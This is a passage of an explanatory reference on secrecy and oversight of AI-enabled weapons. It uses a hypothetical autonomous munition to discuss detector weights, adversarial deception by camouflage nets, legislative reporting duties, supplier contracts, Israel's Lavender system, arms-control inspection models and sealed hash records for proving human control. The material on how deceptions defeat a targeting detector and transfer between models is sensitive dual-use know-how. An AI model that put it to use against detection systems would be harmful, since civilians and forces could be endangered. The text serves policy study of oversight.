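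Secrecy also has drawbacks that are harder to measure. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that secrecy cuts developers off from outside experts. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* warns that adding AI to the secrecy around US national security could make policy less competent.

### A detector has no key to replace

An attacker who gets the design of a cipher but not its key still can't read the messages. A system that depends on a hidden design has no such protection once that design is known, as Dark Reading's *Adversarial Transferability and the Death of Security-by-Obscurity in the Age of AI* explains. The weights of the munition's detector are the closest thing it has to a key, but they are a poor substitute.

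Every munition carries the same weights, so one capture compromises them all. Weights take longer to replace than a cipher key because the army must retrain the detector, run new trials and repeat the legal review. The old deception may still work on the new detector, since deceptions often carry over between models. The enemy also does not need the exact weights, whereas a cipher key with one wrong digit is useless. Qaiss and colleagues found that an approximate copy of a network can work about as well as the original and takes far fewer measurements to obtain.

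Engineers can harden the detector against an enemy who knows it well, but this may reduce its accuracy. Among the models that Fenaux and colleagues tested, hardened ones correctly classified 88% of ordinary pictures on one dataset and 72% on another, compared with 94% and 76% for unhardened ones. A similar loss of accuracy in the munition's detector could lead to more civilian deaths.

The army could also install different detectors in different munitions, so that one deception would be less likely to defeat them all. The experiments by Fenaux and colleagues support mixing defences if the attacker does not know which one it faces. But each detector would need its own trials, so five detectors with 2,995 clean trials each would need 14,975 in total.

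Disclosing a detector therefore does more harm than disclosing a cipher's design, and an army has good reason to keep the weights secret, but it should still expect the secret to get out. If a new detector takes six months to approve, then for six months after a capture the army must either use one that the enemy may understand or stop using the munition. Commanders should plan as if the enemy already knew the main weaknesses. In the valley, they should assume that the tanks are under nets, which raise the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle from 34% to 72%. A commander who would launch only if the enemy did not know about the nets should probably not launch.

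### Who could receive each kind of information?

Marijan notes that armed forces disclose little even about the types of AI-enabled systems they use. Many could probably say more without helping an enemy much. The ratings in the table are this reference's own judgements about the munition, not measurements. "Cleared" means permitted to see classified information.

| Disclosure | Value to overseers | Value to an enemy | Who could receive it |
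|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the munition | High, because nobody can ask about a weapon they have not heard of | Low, especially after first use | The public |
| Rules of use, in general terms | High | Low | The public |
| Exact limits, such as the traffic ceiling | High, because they show how strict the rules are | High if the enemy is willing to endanger civilians | Commanders, legal reviewers, cleared legislators |
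| Overall error rates | High | Low | The public |
| Test results for each kind of camouflage | High | High, because the enemy can act on them cheaply | Commanders, legal reviewers, cleared legislators |
| Operating envelope | High, above all for commanders | Medium, and higher for conditions that the enemy can create | Commanders and legal reviewers in full, the public in outline |
| Training data | Medium, because only experts can find the gaps | High | Engineers and cleared testers |
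| Explanations of individual strikes | Medium, because they help investigators but may be unfaithful | Low for one strike, higher if they reveal a general cue | Investigators in full, victims' relatives in a plain summary |
| Model weights | Low for most overseers, high for testers who can run the model | Very high | Cleared testers on the army's own computers |

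## How can the public and its representatives oversee a secret system?

An army could show cleared legislators its test results for camouflage nets without revealing them to the enemy. But legislators may not receive such results or be able to use them, because most oversight bodies are used to supervising people, budgets and readable rules.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, who has worked as a lawyer for the US National Security Council, examines this problem in her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. The outer box is state secrecy and the inner box is the opaque model. In a podcast about the book, also titled *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), she notes that even insiders have access to only some of the state's secrets. For example, a Justice Department lawyer cleared for a case about nuclear secrets cannot look into a counter-terrorism operation. Deeks judges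 oversight by whether it makes officials act lawfully and competently, justify their decisions and answer for the results.

Legislators have the most power to check an agency, but they may not know which incidents to investigate. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of the book for the legal site Lawfare, explains that members of Congress may not know how much autonomy a weapon has, why it failed or whether it contributed to civilian deaths. If the army reports the tractor strike only as "an attack that killed three civilians", a legislator will ask about the commander's orders and not about hay balers. Many members may also have little wish to investigate, because both parties see AI as key to competing with China.

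Deeks expects little from the courts because judges lack the agencies' expertise, often depend on them for information and tend to defer to them. She still thinks a judge in a civilian case could push developers towards explainable models by refusing to accept "I don't know" as the reason for a decision. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves some surveillance in secret, could also ask how an AI tool contributed to the evidence in front of it, but no American court approves military strikes in advance.

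Government lawyers can stop an unlawful programme early if agencies consult them in time. Deeks doubts that this usually happens, because agencies buy many AI tools from companies and leave lawyers to deal with the problems afterwards. The lawyers may also be unable to trace a contractor's training data. She describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, in three groups, wrote software to enforce a speed limit. The groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets for the same driving data, because the programmers had to settle questions that the law left open, such as whether three seconds of speeding counts. The munition's threshold is a similar choice, and a lawyer who sees only the finished weapon may not realise that an engineer chose it.

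Political pressure can weaken these lawyers further. Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that the law professor Martin Lederman said intelligence officials under President Trump must give him the intelligence he wants or lose their jobs. Inspectors general, who investigate their own departments, face the same pressure. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

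Inspectors and journalists both depend on what insiders can tell them. A source can reveal that a strike was a mistake or hand over a secret memo, but cannot disclose why a model chose the target if nobody knows.

### Deeks's remedies and Patel's objections

Deeks models her main proposal on the American law on covert action, which requires the president to approve each operation personally and inform Congress. She would require the same for very high-risk uses of AI in national security, after the agencies and their lawyers have advised the president. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI and an expert board with access to secrets. She thinks the military should practise "radical transparency" about why it uses AI, how it tests its data and how it trains users to avoid automation bias. Allies could also help, because they see some American secrets and may refuse to cooperate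 with systems they consider unlawful.

In the podcast, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein objects that these measures open only the outer box. An official can report everything to Congress and still be unable to say why a system authorised one missile and not another. Deeks largely agrees but suggests two indirect remedies. If committees regularly ask for a system's explanation, agencies have a reason to obtain systems that produce one. Congress can also withhold funding for a system until the system reaches a set level of accuracy.

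The funding threat is the better of the two. An agency could meet a demand for explanations with heat maps that have little to do with the score, and a committee would have no easy way to tell. Error rates under stated conditions are easier to check because someone else can repeat the trial.

Patel agrees that reporting to Congress would be an improvement, but doubts that the covert-action model fits, because it depends on separate, identifiable actions and some AI systems run in the background all day. Congress would have to define which decisions or incidents require a notice, and decide whether members should see a system's data, an inventory of it, case studies or simulations. Patel also questions whether members and their staff have the expertise to evaluate any of these.

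Her objection is strongest against targeting software that ranks possible targets continuously. For the munition, Congress could choose fairly clear triggers. It could require the army to notify it whenever the army approves a new version of the detector, allows launches in new conditions or finds that a munition has hit something outside its target class. Congress would learn little from thousands of notices about individual launches.

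Patel also warns that "radical transparency" could produce boilerplate. Deeks's example is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate" human judgement, but Patel notes that it does not define the word or say who does. She would prefer specific documents, such as published summaries of the annual inventories of high-impact AI systems that a presidential memorandum of October 2024 required from agencies. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Trump has since rescinded and replaced that memorandum. A president can end inventories that exist only by presidential order, which is a good argument for requiring them by law.

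### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has put some duties into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists three, all owed to the congressional defence committees.

| Provision | When the duty applies | What the committees must receive |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251 of the act for 2024 | Within 30 days of a change to Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons | A description of the change and the reasons for it |
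| Section 1066 of the act for 2025 | Every year from 2025 to 2029, by 31 December | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons approved, exempted from review, under review and refused |
| Section 1061 of the act for 2026 | Within 30 days of any waiver under the directive | The reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last |

These lists would be a real improvement on 2023, when Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to share anything about specific weapons in the review process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The list of refusals may be the most useful, because it could show whether the review ever stops a weapon. The 2026 provision, the U.S. Congress's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, also extended the lists to cover legal reviews.

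But the munition would appear in them as little more than a name and a date. The U.S. Congress's 2025 provision, *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, does not require error rates, limits on use or accounts of mistakes. The directive covers only weapon systems, so the reports would omit the surveillance version of the detector and targeting software that proposes thousands of targets to human officers. Congress may also receive notices of policy changes and waivers only after they have taken effect, though it can still object.

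The annual report has to be unclassified, which DefenseScoop (2024) called notable for public transparency. However, the law only requires the Pentagon to send the report to the committees. It doesn't require publication, and it allows a classified annex. In March 2026, almost three months after the first report was due, the Congressional Research Service still wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed such weapons.

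Military doctrine can be kept from the public even when it is unclassified. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text discusses systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The Pentagon has not released this unclassified text, and the latest public edition is from 2018.

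Congress is considering broader duties for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft would require systems to record target-selection data and "logic". It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would help overseers more, because the munition has no readable targeting rule to record. The committee could use it to see how often the munition dived at farm machinery, even if nobody could explain why.

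On 22 July 2026, the House passed its own version of the act, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The full Senate had not yet begun its debate. In June, Representative Ilhan Omar had offered an amendment that would add an assessment of human command responsibility to the annual report (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, Omar, 2026).

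Members can also write to the Pentagon themselves. On 12 June Senator Ruben Gallego sent the defence secretary questions about the planned revision of the directive and requested answers within two weeks. Gallego (2026) asked whether the Pentagon briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its autonomous warfare group has any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. The letter puts these questions on record, but one senator cannot compel a reply.

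### What Parliament can find out

Britain seems to have no equivalent of these reporting laws. *Proceed with Caution*, the December 2023 report of a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, called for proper democratic oversight of how the government develops and uses such weapons. The committee accepted that some information is sensitive, but said that Parliament has established ways of handling it and that ministers should not use secrecy to avoid accountability.

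The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* says the UK Ministry of Defence was consulting technologists, ethicists, lawyers and civil society, and assessing how its existing legal and safety procedures might need to change. According to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*, the government claims that caution is already part of its approach. That may be true, but consultation cannot replace reporting to Parliament, because the ministry chooses whom to consult and what to tell them.

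The public can learn some things from procurement records. In January 2026 the ministry published a notice naming 26 companies that would work on Asgard, a programme to speed up targeting decisions. The campaign group Drone Wars UK noticed it and told Computer Weekly. It was unclear how much each company would receive, and a contract notice does not show whether the software works.

*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, names secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards as reasons for concern about human control. The group campaigns on these issues, so its account is likely to be critical. But a parliamentary inquiry found a related weakness. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, the Commons Defence Committee found in 2025 that AI expertise had limited influence on what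 the Ministry of Defence buys. If the ministry's buyers did not know which test results to ask for, ministers cannot pass those results to Parliament.

### Suppliers as a further layer of secrecy

A supplier can keep information from the armed forces as well as from the public. Deeks warns that a company may misrepresent its system's reliability, be careless or untruthful about its training data, or refuse to share its data and algorithms with the government. According to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), British evaluators can test leading American models only through trust and goodwill, and both are in short supply.

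The main remedy is the contract, as it is for the records of a strike. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that both chambers' bills would make "government purpose rights" the default in American defence contracts. These rights let the government use a supplier's software, and share it with other contractors, for government work but not for commercial purposes. An independent laboratory could then test the munition's detector without its maker's permission. However, the Senate version is narrower and does not settle how the rights would apply to subcontractors. If the munition's manufacturer had bought the detector from another firm, the army might have rights to everything except the detector, which chooses the target.

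A Pentagon instruction of September 2026 requires contracts to give the military enough rights to operate, maintain, modify and secure its software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. That list does not include investigating a strike or answering a legislature's questions, so a supplier could argue that it has no duty to help with either.

Terms of use are usually as private as the code, but a dispute in early 2026 made some of them public. The AI company Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its models. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and within hours its competitor OpenAI announced its own agreement. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* examines the terms OpenAI published, one of which ruled out using its technology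 "to direct autonomous weapons systems". OpenAI said it would enforce this by running its models only in data centres, not on weapons.

Anthropic rejected that reasoning because a drone can connect to a data centre, where a model could do much of the work leading up to a strike even if a small program on the drone makes the final decision. Another source told The Verge that OpenAI's monitoring software could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack.

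OpenAI also promised human control where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires it. This guarantee is weak because the department, which is OpenAI's customer, writes its own policy. The directive OpenAI cites requires only "appropriate" human judgement, and a few months later the Pentagon was under orders to revise it. A member of the public who read OpenAI's term could not know what it would forbid the following year.

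Even so, the public learned something from the dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the best current models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which is notable because his company sells such models. But the full OpenAI contract remained private, and the public learned what it did only because a supplier and its customer fell out. Companies that agree terms quietly have no similar reason to publish them. Hegseth's response may also discourage other suppliers from objecting, and Deeks told the panel that technology companies have become less interested in ethics since she began her book.

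### Gospel and Lavender

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting software comes from intelligence officers who spoke to journalists. In November 2023, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets. In April 2024, they reported on Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. Both are decision-support systems, since people approve the targets.

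Six intelligence officers said that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. If that total and the reported 10% error rate are both right, roughly 3,700 people were listed by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

The Israeli army denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. War on the Rocks reports that Amnesty International, a UN commission and others have made the broader accusation that Israel knowingly caused thousands of civilian deaths, in part through the reported use of Lavender, and that Israel denies this too.

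The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a database works as a target list if reviewers approve nearly everyone in it within seconds. Testimony from six officers is better evidence than testimony from one, but readers cannot question them, and each may have seen only part of the process. The army had advertised on its own website how quickly Gospel produced targets, which confirms that the system exists but does not show how carefully anyone checked its output.

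Publishing how long reviewers spent on each target and what share they rejected would do much to settle how carefully people reviewed Lavender's targets. It would give an enemy little help in avoiding detection. Neither figure requires an explanation of how Lavender works, so the public is uninformed more because the figures are secret than because the system is opaque.

Americans learned about the preparations for the Minab school strike from officials who spoke to the press. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the inquiry said that planners had to reassess more than a thousand potential targets in days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Such reports are valuable, but they depend on a source willing to risk speaking, and they usually come after people have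 died.

### Ways to oversee without publishing everything

A state can let other people check a weapon without giving the details to everyone.

| Method | How it could work for the munition | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared committee | Legislators read the full trial report in a secure room | Whether the legislators are satisfied |
| Independent tester | An office outside the programme runs its own trials | A summary, if the office may publish one |
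| Redacted summary | The army publishes the legal review without the exact limits or camouflage results | The reasoning, apart from the deletions |
| Delayed release | The army publishes the full file after replacing the detector | Nearly everything, but years late |
| Aggregate statistics | The army publishes yearly numbers of launches and of civilian vehicles hit | Whether results match the promised error rates |

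**Cleared committees** with staff, documents and public support have had great influence. After the Senate's Church Committee investigated secret abuses by intelligence agencies in the 1970s, Congress passed the law that created the surveillance court. A briefing without staff achieves much less. In 2003, after a secret briefing on a surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult anyone who was. A legislator reading the munition's trial report alone would have the same problem. Governments can also limit what a committee sees. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which has access to secret material, complained in 2017 that ministers had withheld key documents about a drone strike in Syria.

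**Independent testers** provide the expertise that legislators lack. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, and the office's public reports have described faults in major weapons such as the F-35 fighter. The Senate committee's draft would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. After such a cut, the office could hardly run the thousands of trials needed for each version of a detector.

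Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would have the same office publish its standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons. The public would then know the standards a weapon had to meet, but not its test results.

**Redacted summaries** have worked well for surveillance. Congress required the government to consider declassifying important opinions of the surveillance court, and Patel says the published versions have shown how some programmes operate and whether agencies followed the rules. She also thinks preparing disclosures strengthens an agency's internal overseers, who would almost certainly have to take part. These opinions are informative partly because a judge outside the agency wrote them, but the armed forces write a munition's legal review themselves and would also choose what to delete. The published summary of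 the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, for example, left out why the Patriot batteries misidentified the jet.

**Delayed release** protects current operations but often comes too late to change them. In 2021 the New York Times published more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, obtained through years of requests and lawsuits. They revealed repeated mistakes in identifying civilians, but only years after many of the strikes. A fixed release date would avoid such lawsuits. For the munition, the date could depend on when the army replaces the detector, although some weaknesses may carry over to the new detector.

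**Aggregate statistics** reveal little that an enemy could use. In 2016 the US director of national intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside active war zones had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants over seven years. Independent estimates ranged from about 200 to more than 900. The official figure gave critics a specific claim to test, though the dispute continued. In 2019 Trump revoked the annual reporting requirement.

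Suppose the army reports that it launched 200 munitions in a year, always within the limit of 50 civilian vehicles for every 10 armoured ones. At the promised error rates, about 10 of them (5%) would hit a civilian vehicle on average, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 17. If the army reports 30, anyone can conclude, without seeing the detector, that either the error rates or the traffic counts were wrong.

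The check fails if the army does not find out what it hit. If it learns of only one in three strikes on civilian vehicles, 30 such strikes appear in the statistics as 10, the number it promised. This is a practical problem in Britain. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Published figures should therefore include how many of the 200 strikes were investigated afterwards.

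## What should rival states tell each other, and can it be checked?

Unlike a country's own legislators, a rival government has no right to ask its army how many strikes it investigated. Armies usually prefer rivals to know as little as possible, but an army may want a rival to understand its weapons when it is trying to deter an attack, or when a weapon has done something nobody ordered.

Deterrence works only if the other side knows what it would face. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) begins with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will automatically destroy life on Earth after a nuclear attack. The Soviets have not yet told anyone about the device, so it deters nobody.

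An attack that nobody ordered creates the opposite problem. Suppose the munition's navigation fails, and it strays across a border and destroys a patrol vehicle. The munition's owner knows this was a malfunction, but the rival sees a burning vehicle and may conclude that somebody ordered the attack.

### A wargame with autonomous weapons

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explored this danger through a wargame. The players faced a future in which China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

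In the game, the fighting escalated until people died, and Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy only each other and that nobody would care. The speed of the autonomous systems contributed to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

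Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. The organisers of a game can tell everyone about such a change, but in a real crisis the rival could not see it because the setting is in the software. The rival might therefore miss the warning.

One exploratory game cannot show how much of the escalation came from autonomy and how much from the players, the scenario or chance. War on the Rocks notes that wargames normally have few runs and uncontrolled variables. The game is evidence that this kind of escalation is possible, but it gives little indication of how likely it is. A later RAND study found that individual technologies are rarely the main cause when deterrence fails, and that the risk is greatest when several of them worsen older causes.

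### When do states reveal a weapon?

Some weapons lose much of their value when a rival learns about them. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes reveal such "clandestine capabilities" for political advantage, whereas earlier scholars mostly thought states had little reason to do so. States are more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and the rival probably cannot respond with countermeasures.

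The second condition favours revealing that the munition can find and attack armoured vehicles without a radio link, but not revealing that its detector misses vehicles under camouflage nets.

A rival also has reason to doubt what it hears. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how states can reveal part of a capability to provoke competitors into spending on defences against something they only partly understand. An army that announced a "fully autonomous" munition might be deterring an attack, exaggerating, or both. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange with Green and Long, raises another danger, that the technology spreads.

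### Enough inspection, but not too much

A state that wants a rival to limit its weapons needs some way to detect cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that most arms control agreements fail because inspections reveal too much other information. Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or arming itself than by keeping the agreement.

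Coe and Vaynman model this as bargaining over many rounds. A simplified version with one round is enough to show the two thresholds. Let $\tau$ be the probability that the inspecting state detects cheating. Cheating brings the inspected state a gain $g$ if it goes undetected and a loss $\ell$ if it does not. The agreement is worth $d$ to the inspecting state, which could instead gain $b\tau$ by exploiting what its inspectors learned. The number $b$ is large if many useful secrets lie close to whatever they inspect. Both sides keep the agreement if

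$$\tau\ell\ge(1-\tau)g\;\Rightarrow\;\tau\ge\frac{g}{g+\ell}\qquad\text{and}\qquad b\tau\le d\;\Rightarrow\;\tau\le\frac{d}{b}$$

The table uses invented values, with $\ell=2$ and $d=4$ throughout.

| Situation | $g$ | $b$ | Lowest $\tau$ that deters cheating | Highest $\tau$ that is safe | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few secrets nearby | 3 | 5 | 60% | 80% | Yes, between 60% and 80% |
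| Many secrets nearby | 3 | 10 | 60% | 40% | No |
| Many secrets, and cheating pays more | 8 | 10 | 80% | 40% | No |

Splitting the difference does not help in the second row. At 50%, inspections are too weak to deter cheating and already reveal too much.

If satellites and spies alone can reach the lower threshold, the two sides don't need inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain the naval agreements between the world wars this way, because espionage could reliably verify limits on building large warships. Broader limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted for fear of exposing its military weaknesses.

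A refusal to allow inspections does not prove that a state is cheating. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, some agreement would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. In the simplified version, this means lowering $b$ instead of arguing over $\tau$. Cryptographers have tried something similar by finding ways to prove a fact without exposing the secrets around it.

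### Why autonomy is so hard to inspect

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for capabilities that are small, quick to deploy and similar to permitted ones. In their example, warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons because warships are large and look different from civilian ships. An autonomous drone is also a physical object, but its autonomy is in its software.

Suppose a treaty allowed remotely piloted munitions and banned autonomous ones. Two drones could have the same airframe, camera, computer and explosive even if only one waited for an operator to confirm the target, and no photograph would show which one. A missing antenna would be a clue, as it was with the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, but an army could fit an antenna and still program the drone to attack without waiting for a signal.

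Inspecting the software directly provides assurance only briefly. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, 50 of which carry forbidden software. Inspectors who examine 100 drones at random have a 99.6% chance of finding at least one of the 50. A clean result from a missile inspection would be reassuring for months, because building new missiles takes time, but the army could load forbidden software onto all 1,000 drones the night after the inspectors leave.

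The inspectors would also see almost everything an enemy wants to know, including the model's weights, the threshold and how the drone responds to jamming. A forbidden update is quick and valuable, which raises the lower threshold, and reading the code is very revealing, which reduces the upper one. Autonomy therefore probably belongs in the third row of the table.

Civilian uses of the same technology make checking harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want to restrict valuable civilian uses. Farms and delivery companies also use drones that recognise objects, so owning the software proves little about military use.

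False accusations are another difficulty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss cheating but never leads to a false accusation. In practice, a drone flying to fixed coordinates can look much like one that chose its own target. If inspectors often confused the two, punishing every apparent violation would destroy the agreement.

### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures need much less inspection, because they do not limit what either side can build. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed several for military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, and later authors have added others. The examples below are invented.

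| Measure | Example for the munition | What a rival could check from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The army announces exercises with the munition in advance | Whether they happen when and where announced |
| Marking | A light or radio signal shows that a system is autonomous | That the mark is there, but not that it is true |
| Incident agreement | The munition keeps away from crewed ships and turns back if it loses its link | Its behaviour in close encounters |
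| Geographic limit | No launches within 20 km of the border | Most violations, by radar |
| Shared test standards | Both armies test what their weapons do when navigation fails | Very little without the results |

Geographic limits look the most useful, because a rival can check them with its own sensors. They also leave time for a warning. A stray munition flying at 100 km/h would need 12 minutes to cross a 20 km buffer, long enough for its owner to telephone the rival. But geographic limits don't help where the two armies already face each other at close range.

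**Marking** is less reliable. Ships have long carried lights that show how they are operating, but in war no army will put a light on a weapon it wants to hide. A drone may also switch between piloted and autonomous flight within seconds. An army could mark a piloted drone as autonomous to blame a deliberate attack on a fault.

**Incident agreements** have a good precedent. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, including a ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns at the other side. Officers from both navies then met every year to review what had gone wrong. Horowitz and Scharre suggest a similar agreement for autonomous systems. A captain can interpret a vague rule, but engineers would have to give an autonomous system an exact one, such as "stay 2 km from any warship". The rival would soon discover that distance and could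 use its ships to push the drones out of an area.

Shared test standards would benefit both sides if they covered failures that neither wants and revealed little about military capability. One example is a test of whether a weapon crosses a border after losing its satellite signal. A common test of how well weapons recognize targets under camouflage nets would reveal far too much.

In 2023, Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues published the results of a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI that OpenAI and a laboratory at Berkeley organised. The measures they listed included crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, and joint exercises. China and the United States have since agreed to try crisis hotlines.

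### The American and Chinese incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) carried the details, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

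The announcement did not define an incident. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had civilian systems in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers could trigger a call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

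Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other government on a threshold for sharing them. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here too, because a useful warning about a faulty system also reveals the fault to the rival.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by 11 November the plan was to hold a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI.

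The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two descriptions Bessent gave of this agreement. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human being. The munition might violate the first version, because it selects the vehicle by itself, but it would satisfy the second, because a commander launches it and one munition is hardly a major operation.

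Nobody outside the talks can tell which version is right. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

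It is unclear from published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting whether the alert channel is working. It is also uncertain whether the channel would carry a warning about a stray weapon, because Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who set up the dialogue according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, are economic officials. A warning could also go unanswered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

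Even if somebody answers, a claim that an attack was an accident may not be convincing. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the strike on its patrol vehicle was deliberate. The munition's owner calls to say it was an accident. An honest owner would always call, and a dishonest one might do so half the time. The chance that the attack was deliberate then falls to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.2\times0.5+0.8\times1}\approx 11\%$$

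If every dishonest owner would also call, the chance that the owner is dishonest is still 20% after the call. But if the owner offers evidence that only one dishonest owner in twenty could fake, the chance falls to about 1%. A channel is therefore much more useful if the two sides can use it to send evidence that is hard to fake.

### Sealed records

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to supply such proof in 2013, in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They wanted states to be able to show that a human had controlled an attack without handing over the records of every attack. A scheme of this kind would work as follows:

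1. During an attack, the control station records the sensor images, the operator's commands and the times of both.
2. A computer adds a long random number to the record and calculates a hash, the same kind of digital fingerprint that an army could use to identify a model version. The random number prevents a rival from guessing possible records and comparing their fingerprints.
3. The army promptly deposits the fingerprint with an international body and keeps the record itself.
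4. Later, another state challenges a particular attack and gives its reasons for thinking that no human was in control.
5. The army opens that one record to inspectors. They recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the one on deposit. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since.
6. The inspectors check whether the record shows a person making the decision, and whether it agrees with other evidence, such as wreckage or radio signals that the rival intercepted.

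In the simplified model, this lowers $b$ considerably, because the inspectors see one record instead of the drone's code. The number of deposits could still reveal how often the army attacks. The army can avoid this by combining each day's fingerprints into one, using a structure called a Merkle tree. Software hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one is left. With 1,024 records, the army can later prove that a particular record was among them by revealing ten other fingerprints.

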